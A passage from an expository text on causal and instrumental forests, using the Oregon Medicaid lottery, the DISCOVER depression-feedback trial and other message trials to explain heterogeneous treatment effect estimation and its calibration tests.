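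If a service needs to measure the effect of use, it can send everyone the same invitation and randomise only those who accept. Half would get the safer mode and half the ordinary one, behind the same switch. Both groups would have read the same message and made the same choice, so neither the warning nor the low take-up would distort the comparison. With 200 people in each half, which would require inviting all 8,000 members of Group A, the standard error would be about 4 points instead of 19. The drawback is ethical, because half of the people who asked for protection wouldn't get it. The service would have to tell people beforehand that this might happen, and some would then decline.

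## The Oregon health insurance lottery: how an instrumental forest works

In 2008 Oregon had about 10,000 new places in a public health insurance programme and far more people who wanted them, so it held a lottery. Winners got the right to apply for insurance, and most never enrolled. The lottery was therefore a random offer with partial take-up, like the invitation to the safer mode, but with tens of thousands of real people. Several research teams have since used its data to grow instrumental forests. Their results show how the method works and how easily an analyst can read too much into its output.

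### The lottery and its take-up

The programme was part of Medicaid, which insures Americans on low incomes. Denteh and Liebert (2022) report in *Who Increases Emergency Department Use?* that the lottery had 89,824 entrants and 35,169 winners, of whom roughly three in ten went on to get the insurance.

Researchers later interviewed 12,229 entrants in the Portland area and measured their blood pressure. Hattab, Doherty and colleagues (2024) found in *Heterogeneity within the Oregon Health Insurance Experiment* that 64% of the winners in this group applied, and that the state rejected just over half of the applications. Winning raised enrolment by 26.8 percentage points, so about a quarter of the sample were compliers. With so few compliers, the standard error of the effect on compliers is about four times that of the effect of winning.

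A winner's whole household could apply, so people with more relatives on the list had a better chance of getting the offer. Analysts of the lottery therefore adjust for household size.

The original analysis found no evidence that coverage improved blood pressure on average, but it did not rule out a modest benefit. In a reply to critics quoted by The Incidental Economist, two of the trial's leaders said they could rule out an average fall in diastolic pressure (the lower of the two blood pressure numbers) of more than 2.7 mmHg. The analysis also left open whether coverage had helped some people and not others.

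### Growing a causal forest

Suppose we want the effect of winning the lottery on a 52-year-old woman with asthma and no hospital bills in the previous year. The data may contain only a handful of women exactly like her, too few to compare winners with losers. A causal forest instead builds a larger comparison group out of people who resemble her in the ways that seem to matter for the effect. Athey, Tibshirani and Wager (2019), in *Generalized Random Forests*, set out the algorithm:

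1. Draw a random subsample of the data and divide it at random into two halves.
2. Use the first half to grow a tree. Try many ways of splitting the people in two, such as "under 50" against "50 and over", and keep the split that best separates people with different effects. Then split each of the two parts in the same way, and continue until the groups are small.
3. Sort the second half of the subsample into the finished tree's final groups, which are called leaves.
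4. Repeat this for thousands of trees. Each tree gets a new subsample, and each split can use only a random selection of characteristics, so the trees differ.
5. For the person of interest, weight everyone else by how often they land in the same leaf as she does, and estimate the effect in this weighted group.

The score for a split into parts of size n₁ and n₂, out of n people in all, is

score = (n₁ × n₂ / n²) × (effect in part 1 − effect in part 2)².

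In an invented group of 400 people whose average effect is −3 mmHg, three possible splits might look like this:

| Split | Sizes | Estimated effects, mmHg | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Under 50 or not | 200 and 200 | +2 and −8 | 25 |
| Men or women | 200 and 200 | −2 and −4 | 1 |
| Kidney failure or not | 20 and 380 | −22 and −2 | 19 |

The tree splits on age. Splitting on kidney failure would make the gap between the effects twice as large, but the first factor in the score penalises splits that separate only a few people, whose estimated effect is mostly noise. An ordinary prediction tree would instead split people into groups with different blood pressure, even if insurance changed blood pressure by the same amount in every group.

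After B trees, the weight of person i in the neighbourhood of someone with characteristics x is

αᵢ(x) = (1/B) × the sum, over the trees in which i shares a leaf with x, of 1 / (number of people in that leaf).

In a forest of three trees, a man might share a leaf of four people with our 52-year-old in the first tree, no leaf in the second, and a leaf of two in the third. His weight would then be (1/4 + 0 + 1/2) / 3 = 0.25. The weights of all the people add up to 1.

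### Why each tree uses two halves

The division in the first step is called honest estimation. It stops a tree from using the same noise both to choose a split and to estimate the effect on each side.

Suppose insurance affects nobody's blood pressure, and an analyst compares its estimated effect between people with and without each of 20 unrelated traits, such as owning a dog or having a middle name. If each difference has a standard error of 3 mmHg, the largest of the 20 will typically exceed 6 mmHg. A tree split on that trait would show a large but spurious difference if the effects were estimated from the same people used to choose the split. In the other half of the subsample, the expected difference is zero.

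The price is less data. By default, according to the R documentation for instrumental forests, the software gives each tree half the sample and uses half of that to choose the splits. With 12,134 people, about 3,000 choose the splits and another 3,000 fill the leaves. (Statisticians disagree about whether honesty is worth this cost, a debate that the next section takes up.)

Even when each tree is honest, analysts cannot safely test the forest's predictions on the people who trained it, because over thousands of trees nearly everyone falls sometimes in one half and sometimes in the other. Analysts instead use cross-fitting, as Kireyev did with the chatbot logs. They divide everyone into, say, ten parts, called folds, and predict the effect for the people in each fold with a forest grown on the other nine. They then sort people into fifths by predicted benefit and estimate the effect in each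 fifth from the actual outcomes.

The five estimates should rise or fall with the ranking if the forest has learned something, and differ only by chance if it has not.

### From the offer to the insurance

So far the forest estimates the effect of winning. The effect of having insurance is a harder problem, because people decided whether to apply and the state decided whether to accept them. An instrumental forest uses the same kind of weights but estimates a ratio:

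τ(x) = Cov(Y, Z | x) / Cov(W, Z | x).

Here Y is the outcome, Z is 1 for people who won, W is 1 for people with insurance, and Cov is covariance, a measure of how much two quantities move together. When Z is a yes-or-no offer and a share p of people got it, each covariance equals p(1 − p) times the difference in averages between those who got the offer and those who didn't. The p(1 − p) cancels, leaving the difference in average outcomes divided by the difference in insurance rates. This is the familiar division by take-up, and it gives the conditional complier effect.

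An invented neighbourhood of eight people shows the calculation.

| Weight | Won the lottery | Insured | Systolic blood pressure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | yes | yes | 116 |
| 0.1 | yes | yes | 120 |
| 0.1 | yes | no | 122 |
| 0.1 | yes | no | 126 |
| 0.2 | no | no | 122 |
| 0.1 | no | yes | 118 |
| 0.1 | no | no | 124 |
| 0.1 | no | no | 129 |

The weighted average blood pressure is 120 mmHg among the winners and 123 among the losers, so the effect of the offer is −3 mmHg. By weight, 60% of the winners and 20% of the losers have insurance, so the offer raises coverage by 40 percentage points. The complier effect is therefore −3 / 0.4 = −7.5 mmHg. The covariances give the same answer. Since p is 0.5, the offer's covariance with blood pressure is 0.25 × (−3) = −0.75 and its covariance with insurance is 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.1, and their ratio is −7.5. A real neighbourhood spreads its weight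 over far more than eight people, because an estimate from so few would be almost pure noise.

The forest computes this ratio once, from the pooled weights, instead of averaging the ratios from separate trees. Suppose the offer lowers blood pressure by 3 mmHg in the leaves of two trees, but take-up is 10% in one and 50% in the other. The separate ratios are −30 and −6, which average −18. Pooling the leaves first gives −3 / 0.3 = −10. Athey and colleagues adopted the weights because ratios estimated from small, noisy samples are biased, and averaging thousands of them would not remove the bias.

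The splits have to change as well. Recomputing the ratio for every possible split would be slow, so the software computes it once for the group it is about to divide and gives each person the number

ρᵢ = (Zᵢ − average Z) × [(Yᵢ − average Y) − τ × (Wᵢ − average W)],

where τ is the group's complier effect. The part in square brackets is the outcome that the group's average effect fails to explain. The tree then looks for a split that separates high values of ρ from low ones. If chance alone determined who got the offer, the average of ρ in any part of the group is roughly

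p(1 − p) × take-up in that part × (complier effect in that part − τ).

A difference in take-up alone does not produce a split, because the last bracket is zero when insurance has the same effect on everyone. Low take-up in a subgroup also weakens the signal, so the forest may miss that subgroup even when its complier effect is unusual.

A causal forest fitted to the offer behaves differently. If insurance raised a score by 10 points among all compliers, but take-up were 30% in one group and 60% in another, the offer would have effects of 3 and 6, and the forest would tend to split the groups. The estimates of Hattab and colleagues contain a real case. Winning improved a mental health score by 0.33 points among people aged 19 to 34 and by 0.66 among those aged 49 to 64. Take-up was also higher in the older group, at 31.9% against 22.3%. Dividing gives complier effects of about 2.1 and 1.5,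 so the older group's advantage shrinks from 100% to 40%. (Neither gap is distinguishable from chance.)

Before any of this, the software subtracts from each person's Y, W and Z the values predicted from their characteristics. In Oregon, this step can adjust for household size because it compares each person's lottery result with the chance of winning for someone from a household of that size.

### Who seemed to benefit

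In *Heterogeneous effects of Medicaid coverage on cardiovascular risk factors*, Inoue, Athey and colleagues (2024) grew an instrumental forest from 2,000 subsamples of the lottery data. They had blood pressure readings for 12,134 people. The forest could split on age, sex, race, education, ten earlier diagnoses, and hospital and emergency charges from the 14 months before the lottery.

Across the whole sample, the team estimates that insurance changed systolic pressure (the higher number) by −0.62 mmHg, with a 95% interval from −3.16 to +1.73. The forest predicted a fall for 9,158 people, about three-quarters of the sample, whom the team calls the high-benefit group. In this group, the estimated effect was −4.96 mmHg (−7.80 to −2.48). A fall of 5 mmHg is large enough to matter for heart disease, and the team compares it to the effect of lifestyle changes.

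The high-benefit group had used little healthcare. Their earlier charges averaged $290, compared with about $7,700 for the remaining quarter of participants, and 10% had been diagnosed with high blood pressure, compared with 44%. The figures for the remaining quarter are calculated from the published totals. Inoue and colleagues suggest that insurance changed more for the high-benefit group because they had lacked access to doctors.

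They call the forest well calibrated, based on a plot of the estimated effects in cross-fitted fifths of the sample. The plot is good evidence about the ranking, because if the true effect were the same everywhere, five independent estimates would fall in the predicted order only 1 time in 120. It is much weaker evidence of the size of the effect in any one fifth, since each fifth has about 2,400 people and each estimate has a margin of error of roughly 5 or 6 mmHg.

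The published results for smaller groups are also imprecise. Among the 30% of people with the largest predicted benefit, the estimated fall was 6.76 mmHg, with an interval from 2.60 to 11.55. That is not clearly different from the fall in the high-benefit group as a whole, so the forest's predictions may not separate people within that group very well.

### What happened to the other quarter

Inoue and colleagues conclude that people who did not benefit diluted the gains of those who did. That explanation does not fit the numbers very well. The high-benefit group contains about 71% of the insured winners. If insurance had lowered their blood pressure by 4.96 mmHg and had no effect on anyone else, the average effect would have been about −3.5 mmHg. The actual average was −0.62 mmHg, with an interval that excludes −3.5.

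For the two published figures to fit together, insurance must have raised blood pressure in the remaining quarter by about 10 mmHg:

(−0.62 − 0.71 × (−4.96)) / 0.29 ≈ +10.

The article's main results don't include an estimate for this group, so this figure is a rough reconstruction, with a margin of error of perhaps 5 mmHg. Still, it suggests that the average effect was small because harm to this group offset benefits to others, rather than because insurance had little effect on many people. If the figure is right, insurance seriously harmed people who were already sick and already seeing doctors, and it is hard to think of a mechanism for that.

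The other possibility is that the method exaggerated the contrast between the groups, which could happen if the predictions used to sort people came partly from their own blood pressure readings. The study's methods section describes cross-fitting for the fifths but doesn't mention it for the high-benefit group. The discussion of limitations, however, implies that all predictions came from forests trained without the person's fold. Charges, one of the most important characteristics in the forest, were also missing for about 17% of people, and the team filled them in with predictions.

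One result in the same article avoids most of this problem. The team grew a second forest for HbA1c, a measure of long-term blood sugar, and picked out 7,212 people whom it predicted to benefit. Their earlier charges were even lower, averaging $88. Insurance lowered their systolic pressure by 2.82 mmHg, with an interval from 0.04 to 5.65. Blood pressure was not used to select them, so chance variation in it cannot have inflated this result much. The implied effect on everyone else is a rise of about 2 mmHg, small enough to be noise.

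This more believable estimate suggests that insurance may well have lowered blood pressure among people who had used little healthcare, but by closer to 3 mmHg than 5. The result is only just statistically significant.

The evidence that access to care explains the benefit is mixed. If it did, we would expect insurance to increase doctor visits and prescriptions more in the high-benefit group than in the whole sample, but Inoue and colleagues found no sign of this. They did find that people in the high-benefit group had spent $3,837 less before the lottery than a model predicted they would have spent with insurance, while the gap for the others was close to zero. But the forest had largely selected the high-benefit group for low spending, so such a gap was almost certain to appear.

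UCLA Health's *Medicaid coverage helps people improve their cardiovascular health, UCLA-led research suggests* quotes the senior author describing the results as "robust evidence" that insurance lowers blood pressure. But the research article says the findings need validation in other data.

### Other forests from the same lottery

*Machine Learning Detects Heterogeneous Effects of Medicaid Coverage on Depression* (Goto, Inoue and colleagues, 2024) analysed 10,068 of the people interviewed in Portland. Insurance reduced the share who screened positive for depression by 8.8 percentage points on average, and by 21.5 percentage points in the half of the sample with the larger predicted benefit.

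Dilution is a reasonable explanation here, because the other half shows no sign of a large harm. In that half, 23.2% of the control group and 23.5% of the treated group screened positive, so insurance seems to have done little for these people.

The forest's predictions also mostly reflected age. The half with the larger predicted benefit averaged 51 years old, and the other half 31. When Goto and colleagues replaced the forest with the rule "insure people aged 50 or over", the estimated reduction was 23.1 points, as good as the forest's. They chose the cut-off after looking at the forest's predictions for the same people, so 23.1 is probably somewhat too high. But the age rule is easier for an official to explain, and the team might not have thought of it without the forest. In *Heterogeneous Impact of Medicaid Expansion Program in Oregon*, Jalali used a forest to analyse happiness, depression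 and medical costs, and also found that age affected the response.

Denteh and Liebert used hospital records for 24,615 people to study emergency department visits. An earlier analysis had found that insurance made people 7 percentage points more likely to visit an emergency department. The forest-based estimate of the average increase was 4.5 percentage points and was not statistically significant (p = 0.11). The largest increases were among men, people under 50, people who had received food assistance, and people who had already used emergency departments for problems that a family doctor could treat.

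Denteh and Liebert say that a small group, about 14% of participants, drives the overall increase, but the data fit a widespread moderate increase about as well. The 14% are the people whose individual estimates are significantly above zero at the 10% level, and only 8% of participants qualify at the 5% level. An estimate can miss significance because it is imprecise, even when the true effect is above zero. The median estimate was an increase of 7 points, so at least half of the participants had a predicted increase larger than the average.

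Some of the individual estimates are also impossible. The lowest, −1.12, would mean that insurance lowered someone's chance of a visit by 112 percentage points. This can happen when the forest divides by a small, noisy take-up, as with the small groups in the previous section. Such estimates are a good reason not to take an instrumental forest's individual predictions literally, and to use them only to sort people into groups large enough to evaluate.

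Hattab and colleagues are the most sceptical. They fitted forests for eight outcomes, including doctor visits, prescriptions, spending and self-reported health, and found "quite weak evidence" that effects differed. The effect of winning the lottery differed by less than a quarter of a standard deviation between the most and least responsive subgroups on every outcome. They chose not to discuss the subgroups further for the effect of insurance because the intervals were so wide.

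| Analysis | Outcome | Average effect of insurance | Who responded more |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inoue and colleagues | Systolic blood pressure | −0.6 mmHg | People with low earlier charges and fewer diagnoses |
| Goto and colleagues | Positive screen for depression | −8.8 points | Older people with more health conditions |
| Denteh and Liebert | Any emergency visit | +4.5 points | Men, people under 50, earlier emergency users |
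| Hattab and colleagues | Eight outcomes | Mostly modest | No clear pattern |

The average effects are modest in all the studies. The findings on age are partly consistent, since older people gained more in mental health and younger people accounted for more of the extra emergency visits. The findings on health conditions differ. In Goto and colleagues' forest, people with more diagnoses had a larger reduction in depression. In Hattab and colleagues' estimates, winning the lottery barely changed the mental health score of people at high medical risk (−0.04 points) and raised it by 0.68 points among the rest, though the intervals overlap.

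Some of the disagreement comes from method, because Hattab and colleagues compared groups defined in advance, such as men and women, while a forest's ranking can combine several traits into a sharper contrast. But all four studies use the same lottery, and three use nearly the same interviews. A chance imbalance between lottery winners and losers would appear in all of them, so their agreement is weaker support than agreement among four separate experiments.

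The studies also show that who benefits depends on the outcome measured. *The High-benefit Approach* (Inoue, 2025) presents the blood pressure and depression results as two examples of the same strategy, but they would select different people. A 55-year-old with high blood pressure and large hospital bills would rank near the top for one and near the bottom for the other. A chat service would face the same problem if its safer mode increased helpline calls in one group of users and reduced distress in another.

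### Using forests to test the offer itself

All these estimates rely on exclusion (winning affected health only through insurance) and monotonicity (nobody went without insurance because they won). The data can sometimes refute these assumptions. *Instrument Validity Tests with Causal Forests* (Farbmacher, Guber and Klaassen, 2020) shows how to look for violations that occur only in some groups.

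The test relies on a simple count. If both assumptions hold, people who got the offer and still don't use the measure are all never-takers. Non-users who didn't get the offer include the same share of never-takers and the compliers as well. Non-users with any particular outcome must therefore be at least as common without the offer as with it:

P(outcome in a given range, no use | no offer) ≥ P(outcome in the same range, no use | offer).

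A matching rule applies to users, who must be at least as common with the offer as without it.

An invented version of the safer-mode trial has 1,000 invited and 1,000 uninvited users. Of the uninvited users, 250 (25%) seek human help. Suppose the invitation's wording raises help-seeking by 10 points, to 35%, among people who never switch the mode on.

| Take-up | Invited non-users | Of these, seek help | Uninvited users who seek help | Violation visible? |
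| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 950 | about 333 | 250 | yes |
| 30% | 700 | 245 | 250 | no |

At a take-up of 5%, the invited users who sought help without using the mode outnumber all the uninvited users who sought help. This cannot happen if the invitation works only through the mode. At 30%, the comparison does not reveal the same direct effect, because more compliers are missing from the invited non-users and their absence offsets it.

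A violation is therefore easier to find in groups with low take-up or an unusually strong direct effect. Farbmacher and colleagues use a causal forest to search for such groups. The treatment is the offer, and the result is whether a person is a non-user with an outcome in a given range. They do the same for users. The forest estimates how the offer changes each result for different people, and short trees then pick out groups where the change seems to have the wrong sign. They choose the groups in one half of the data, test them in the other, and then swap the halves. The significance threshold becomes stricter as the number of groups grows.

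Finding a violation in one group casts doubt on the offer as an instrument for everyone, since the search may have missed violations in other groups. Finding no violation is only weak evidence that none exists, as the second row of the table shows. The method also assumes that the offer was random, which is reasonable for a lottery.

Farbmacher and colleagues name the Oregon lottery as a suitable case for the test, but apply it to the Vietnam draft lottery and a study of family size. On monotonicity alone, Hattab and colleagues' estimates show no sign that the offer reduced enrolment in any group. Winning raised enrolment by 19 points even among non-white women, the least responsive group they list.

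Exclusion is more doubtful, at least for mental health. Entrants knew whether they had won, and Goto and colleagues acknowledge that knowing this could have affected mood directly. Winning may have cheered people up, but about a third of the winners in the Portland sample applied and were then turned down, which may have had the opposite effect. An analyst could apply the test to depression scores and look for groups in which uninsured winners were depressed more often than never-takers and compliers together could explain.

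### People the lottery did not reach

Even with a perfect lottery, a perfect instrumental forest estimates effects only for compliers. Inoue and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to populations with a different pattern of compliance.

Many of the lottery winners who stayed uninsured had not refused insurance. In an early survey that Hattab and colleagues analysed, about 40% of the winners who didn't apply said they hadn't finished the application, and the most common reason for rejection was having too much income or savings. Non-white winners applied almost as often as white winners (62% against 64%), yet their take-up was 10 percentage points lower. A forest can allow for differences recorded in the data, for example by giving more weight to non-white compliers, but not for whatever made one person complete the paperwork within 45 days while another of the same age, race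 and health gave up. If people who complete the paperwork are also more likely to take a daily pill, insurance will improve compliers' blood pressure more than it would everyone else's.

Analysts can easily forget this when they move from estimates to policy. Goto and colleagues calculated the cost of preventing a case of depression by multiplying the complier effect by the number of people in the sample. This assumes that everyone would respond like the quarter whom the lottery moved into insurance.

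Emergency visits rose in Oregon but fell in Massachusetts after that state passed a reform in 2006 requiring most adults to have insurance. Denteh and Liebert describe an analysis by the economist Amanda Kowalski, who attributes the difference to who gained insurance under each policy. When she extended the Oregon results to the kind of people who gained coverage in Massachusetts, the two findings no longer conflicted. Denteh and Liebert note that the states also differed in other ways, so this may not be the whole explanation. But a company that tests a safer mode by invitation and then makes it compulsory is moving from Oregon's situation to Massachusetts's. Its forest will have no data on how the mode affects people who declined the invitation.

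## Two message trials: testing whether responses really differ

A causal forest's predictions vary even when the true effect is the same for everyone, so an evaluator needs tests to distinguish real differences from noise. Two message trials show how these tests work and how little they can detect in samples of about a thousand people. In both trials the researchers decided what each participant would see, so the estimated effects don't need to be divided by take-up and an ordinary causal forest is enough.

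### Feedback after a depression questionnaire

In the German DISCOVER trial, adults filled in an online depression questionnaire. Those whose answers suggested at least moderate depression were randomly assigned to one of three groups. The first group got no feedback. People in the second got their result, advice to see a doctor or mental health professional, and information about depression and its treatment. People in the third got a version of this feedback tailored to their symptoms and preferences. A chatbot that detects signs of depression could show users a very similar message.

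On average, the feedback made no difference to symptoms six months later. Klee, Jaeger and colleagues (2025), in *Heterogeneity in Effects of Automated Results Feedback After Online Depression Screening*, looked for people it had nevertheless helped or harmed. They used the 946 participants with complete data, none of whom had been diagnosed with depression or treated for it in the previous year. The outcome was the change in a symptom score that runs from 0 to 27 and averaged just under 15 at the start.

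Klee and colleagues randomly split the participants into a training half and a test half. They grew a forest of 2,000 trees on the training half and used it to predict effects for people in the test half. They grew a second forest on the test half to estimate the actual effects on those people.

| Compared with no feedback | Average effect in the test half, points (standard error) | AUTOC, points (95% interval) |
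| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard feedback | −0.24 (0.55) | −0.48 (−1.62 to 0.67) |
| Tailored feedback | −0.16 (0.57) | 0.06 (−1.21 to 1.33) |
| Either kind | −0.48 (0.49) | −0.20 (−1.30 to 0.89) |

A negative average effect means that feedback reduced symptoms, but none of these effects is distinguishable from zero. The last row is the least reliable because the article gives the chance of receiving feedback as 50%, although two-thirds of participants got one kind or the other. AUTOC, explained below, measures whether the forest ranked people correctly.

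The article charts the spread of the predictions in four equal groups, from the most to the least favourable predicted effect, and gives no numerical range. If the predictions were informative, the estimated effects should worsen from one group to the next. For tailored feedback, the group that did better had the second most favourable predictions, which looks more like chance than successful prediction.

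### The best linear predictor test

Chernozhukov, Demirer and colleagues (2017) propose a more formal check in *Generic Machine Learning Inference on Heterogenous Treatment Effects in Randomized Experiments*. Because they hold that nobody can guarantee that a forest with dozens of traits estimates the conditional average effect well, they treat its predictions as a rough guess and test only whether the guess contains any information.

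The analyst grows the forest on one part of the data, predicts an effect S for each person in the other part, and fits this regression there:

Y = α + γB + β₁(W − p) + β₂(W − p)(S − S̄) + error.

Y is the outcome, W is 1 for people who got the message and 0 for the rest, and p is the chance of getting the message. S̄ is the average prediction. B is the person's predicted outcome without the message, and including it reduces noise. If p differs between people, the regression weights each person by 1 / (p(1 − p)).

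The coefficient β₁ is the average effect. β₂ is how many points the real effect rises, on average, for each extra point of predicted effect. In the safer-mode example, the invitation changes help-seeking by +3 points in Group A and −12 in Group B, a gap of 15 points. The table shows the results the test would give for four different forests, ignoring sampling noise.

| Predicted effect in Group A | Predicted effect in Group B | β₂ |
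| --- | --- | --- |
| +3 | −12 | 1 |
| +6 | −24 | 0.5 |
| +1 | −4 | 3 |
| −1 | +4 | −3 |

A β₂ of 0.5 means the forest exaggerates the differences twofold, and 3 means it understates them. A negative value means it predicts larger effects for the groups whose effects are actually smaller. β₁ is zero in every row because the average effect is zero.

β₂ can also be zero for two very different reasons. Perhaps everyone responds alike, or perhaps the forest split on irrelevant traits. A forest that predicted larger effects for dog owners would get a β₂ of zero in this example, despite the 15-point gap between the groups. The test can therefore confirm that effects differ but can't establish that they are the same.

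Klee and colleagues ran this kind of calibration check. The predicted differences did not significantly improve on predicting the average effect for everyone.

Their result depends on one random split, which is a weakness. Tailored feedback had an estimated average effect of −0.38 points in the training half and −0.16 in the test half, so chance alone shifts the figures noticeably. Chernozhukov and colleagues also warn that researchers who use a single split may look for one that supports what they already believe. They recommend repeating the analysis over many splits, reporting the median estimate and median p-value, and setting a stricter threshold to allow for the extra uncertainty. *Training and Testing with Multiple Splits* (2025) proved a central limit theorem for estimators that combine splits, and this kind of result justifies ordinary confidence intervals.

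### The ranking curve and its summary

An evaluator may care less about the size of the predictions than about their order, for instance when there is money to reach only a fifth of users. Yadlowsky, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Treatment Prioritization Rules via Rank-Weighted Average Treatment Effects*, test the order with a curve called the targeting operator characteristic, or TOC. After ranking people by predicted benefit, the analyst calculates for each share u

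TOC(u) = average effect among the top share u − average effect among everyone.

If the ranking is useless, the curve is flat at zero. A rank-weighted average treatment effect (RATE) summarises the curve in one number. The AUTOC is the area under the curve, and the Qini coefficient is the area after multiplying the curve's height at each point by u.

Suppose a forest ranks all of Group A above Group B. The invitation's average effect among everyone is zero, so the curve stays at 3 points through the top 80%. It then falls as members of Group B enter, reaching zero when everyone is included. The AUTOC is about 2.7 points and the Qini coefficient is 1.2.

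The AUTOC puts most weight on the people at the very top of the ranking, while the Qini coefficient treats both ends alike. An evaluator who suspects that a measure harms a small group can therefore rank people by predicted harm and use the AUTOC.

The same test works for any rule, including "newest accounts first", because it depends only on the order in which the rule ranks people. It can also show whether a forest beats that rule. The estimate needs only one number per person that on average equals the person's conditional effect, such as the doubly robust score from the refusal study. Yadlowsky and colleagues found no significant differences in effect in two large blood pressure trials, but they found strong evidence of differences for some campaigns in a large advertising experiment.

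Sverdrup, Petukhova and Wager (2024), in *Estimating Treatment Effect Heterogeneity in Psychiatry*, give an example in which the test detects a difference in responses. They studied 2,542 American soldiers and estimated how much each soldier's chance of avoiding post-traumatic stress disorder would rise if combat stress during a deployment were low instead of high. The average increase was 6.3 percentage points, and it was about 11 points higher than that among the fifth of held-out soldiers with the largest predicted effects. The AUTOC was 0.063 with a standard error of 0.028, which gives a p-value of 0.02. Combat stress was not randomly assigned, so this result also depends on whether 410 background variables capture the relevant differences between the soldiers.

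In DISCOVER, the people ranked highest were those the forest predicted would do worst with feedback. A positive AUTOC would mean that they did do worse than average. All three intervals include zero, and two of the estimates are negative.

### Why a difference needs more data than an average

Klee and colleagues claim more than their data can support when they conclude that there are "no latent subgroups that vary in their response to feedback".

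The test half contained about 316 people for each comparison of one kind of feedback with none, or about 79 in each quarter of the ranking. The standard error of the average effect was 0.55 points, which implies roughly 1.1 for the effect in each quarter and 1.6 for the difference between the top and bottom quarters. If feedback had lowered the symptom score by 1.5 points in one of those two quarters and raised it by 1.5 in the other, the trial would have had only about an even chance of detecting the difference, even if the forest's ranking had been perfect.

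In the safer-mode example with 10,000 users, the invitation's average effect has a standard error of about 0.87 points. The standard error is about 1 point for the effect in Group A and about 2 points for the effect in Group B, because Group B has far fewer users. The difference between the two effects has a standard error of 2.2 points because it combines both errors.

In general, if a share q of users belongs to one group and the rest to the other, then

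sample for the difference / sample for the average = 1 / (q(1 − q)),

when both are equally large and the outcome varies equally in both groups. For two equal groups the ratio is 4, the figure in the 2026 trial guidelines. For Group B, which makes up a fifth of the users, it is 6.25. For a group that makes up 5% of users, it is 21.

The 15-point gap in the original example is large enough for the trial to detect easily. In a milder, more realistic version, the invitation still adds 3 points in Group A but does nothing in Group B. The average effect is 2.4 points, and the trial has a 79% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% level, but only a 28% chance of detecting that the two groups differ. Raising the latter to 80% would take about 41,000 users.

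These figures apply to an analyst who already knows about Groups A and B. A forest has to find them, which uses up part of the data. An analyst who tests many possible groups also has to set a stricter threshold for each.

Companies usually size drug trials to detect an average effect, so a trial can have too little data to reveal important differences in how people respond. For this reason, Sechidis, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Using Individualized Treatment Effects to Assess Treatment Effect Heterogeneity*, begin with an overall test for differing effects but continue the analysis whatever its result. They then rank traits without a cut-off, for doctors and other experts to weigh against outside evidence. This makes sense for a safety measure too, where overlooking a harmed group may be worse than investigating a false lead. The ranked list is a set of suggestions for the next trial,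 and an evaluator shouldn't present it as a finding.

### Would a forest without honesty have found more?

Honest estimation makes the shortage of data worse, because it leaves only half of each tree's subsample for choosing the splits. With the default settings of the grf package, that half would have been about 80 people for one DISCOVER comparison.

Hou and Fernández-Loría (2025), in *Honesty in Causal Forests*, compared the accuracy of causal forests with and without honesty on 7,500 benchmark datasets. The datasets combine real records on infants with simulated treatments and outcomes, so the true effect for every individual is known. They trained each forest on 4,000 people. In 7,004 of the datasets, at least one kind of forest passed a test for differing effects. The forest without honesty was more accurate in about 75% of these.

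Whether honesty helped depended on how strongly the effects differed relative to the noise in the outcome. Where this signal was strong, honest forests needed up to 27% more data to match non-honest forests. In the tenth of datasets with the weakest signal, they needed about 7% less.

Honesty stops a tree from exaggerating the effects it finds, but it leaves fewer people for choosing the splits, so the tree more often puts people with different effects in the same leaf. When the differences are large, missing them is a bigger problem than exaggerating them.

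Hou and Fernández-Loría recommend choosing between the two by checking their predictions on held-out data. They think honesty can still be useful when the goal is a confidence interval or a hypothesis test. An analyst can also use an honest forest for the intervals and a different one to decide whom to target.

The best linear predictor test and the AUTOC, described above, don't depend on honesty inside the forest. Both evaluate the predictions on people left out of training, so a forest that has fitted noise will do badly. An evaluator can therefore try the forest with and without honesty, as long as the choice between them doesn't use the final test data.

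For DISCOVER, turning honesty off would probably not have helped, because the sample was less than a tenth the size of the benchmark's and showed no sign of a signal. Hou and Fernández-Loría suggest that a causal forest may be the wrong tool in such cases.

### Stories about the reader's own future

*The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports two trials of a system that asks people about their lives and then helps them write a story in which a distant policy risk affects them personally. The system writes an opening and suggests the next few words whenever the writer pauses. In one trial, with 1,007 Americans, the story was about a 14-month wait for a specialist after cuts to science funding. In the other, with 894, it was about a cyberattack on satellites that disrupted the writer's daily routine.

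The researchers compared the system with two alternatives. Some participants read an expert's story on the same topic, and others used the system to write an unrelated story about meeting a celebrity or hearing sounds turn into colours. The researchers measured how close the risk felt to participants and how strongly participants supported policies against it. Effects are in standard deviations, with 95% intervals.

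| Outcome and comparison | Science funding | Satellite security |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Closeness, against the expert's story | 0.36 (0.22 to 0.49) | 0.38 (0.24 to 0.51) |
| Closeness, against unrelated writing | 0.80 (0.66 to 0.94) | 0.90 (0.74 to 1.05) |
| Policy support, against the expert's story | 0.16 (0.00 to 0.32) | 0.54 (0.39 to 0.69) |
| Policy support, against unrelated writing | 0.10 (−0.05 to 0.24) | 0.67 (0.52 to 0.82) |

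The effects on closeness are large and nearly the same in both trials, but the design almost guaranteed part of this, because one question asked whether participants could clearly imagine how funding cuts might affect them, minutes after they had spent six minutes imagining it. The effects on policy support are more informative, and they differ a lot between topics. Ashkinaze and colleagues think this is because people had more settled opinions about science funding. Nobody followed up with the participants, so the effects may have faded within days.

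### The best linear projection

To see who responded more, Ashkinaze and colleagues grew a separate forest of 2,000 honest trees for each outcome and comparison, eight in all. They summarised each with a best linear projection. Its name and initials are confusingly close to those of the best linear predictor test, but it answers a different question. The predictor test regresses outcomes on the forest's predictions to see whether the predictions are any good. The projection regresses each person's doubly robust score Γ on the person's traits to see which traits go with larger effects:

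Γ = β₀ + β₁ × trait 1 + β₂ × trait 2 + … + error.

In the safer-mode example, an analyst could use a single trait that is 1 for members of Group B and 0 for everyone else. Projecting the invitation's effect onto this trait would give β₀ = +3, the effect in Group A, and β₁ = −15, the difference between the groups.

The analyst has to use the scores, not the forest's predictions. The forest has smoothed the predictions, so a regression on them would describe the forest's model, including its mistakes, and give standard errors that are much too small.

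A projection fits a straight line to a relationship that may be curved. If a warning backfired among both the youngest and the oldest users, the coefficient for age could be zero.

The eight projections contain 120 coefficients for traits and writing behaviour. If none of these made a difference, about six coefficients would have p-values below 0.05 by chance, but nine did. Ashkinaze and colleagues therefore also report q-values, which control the share of false findings among accepted results. For example, higher income was associated with a smaller effect on closeness in the science trial, with a p-value of 0.03 but a q-value of 0.45.

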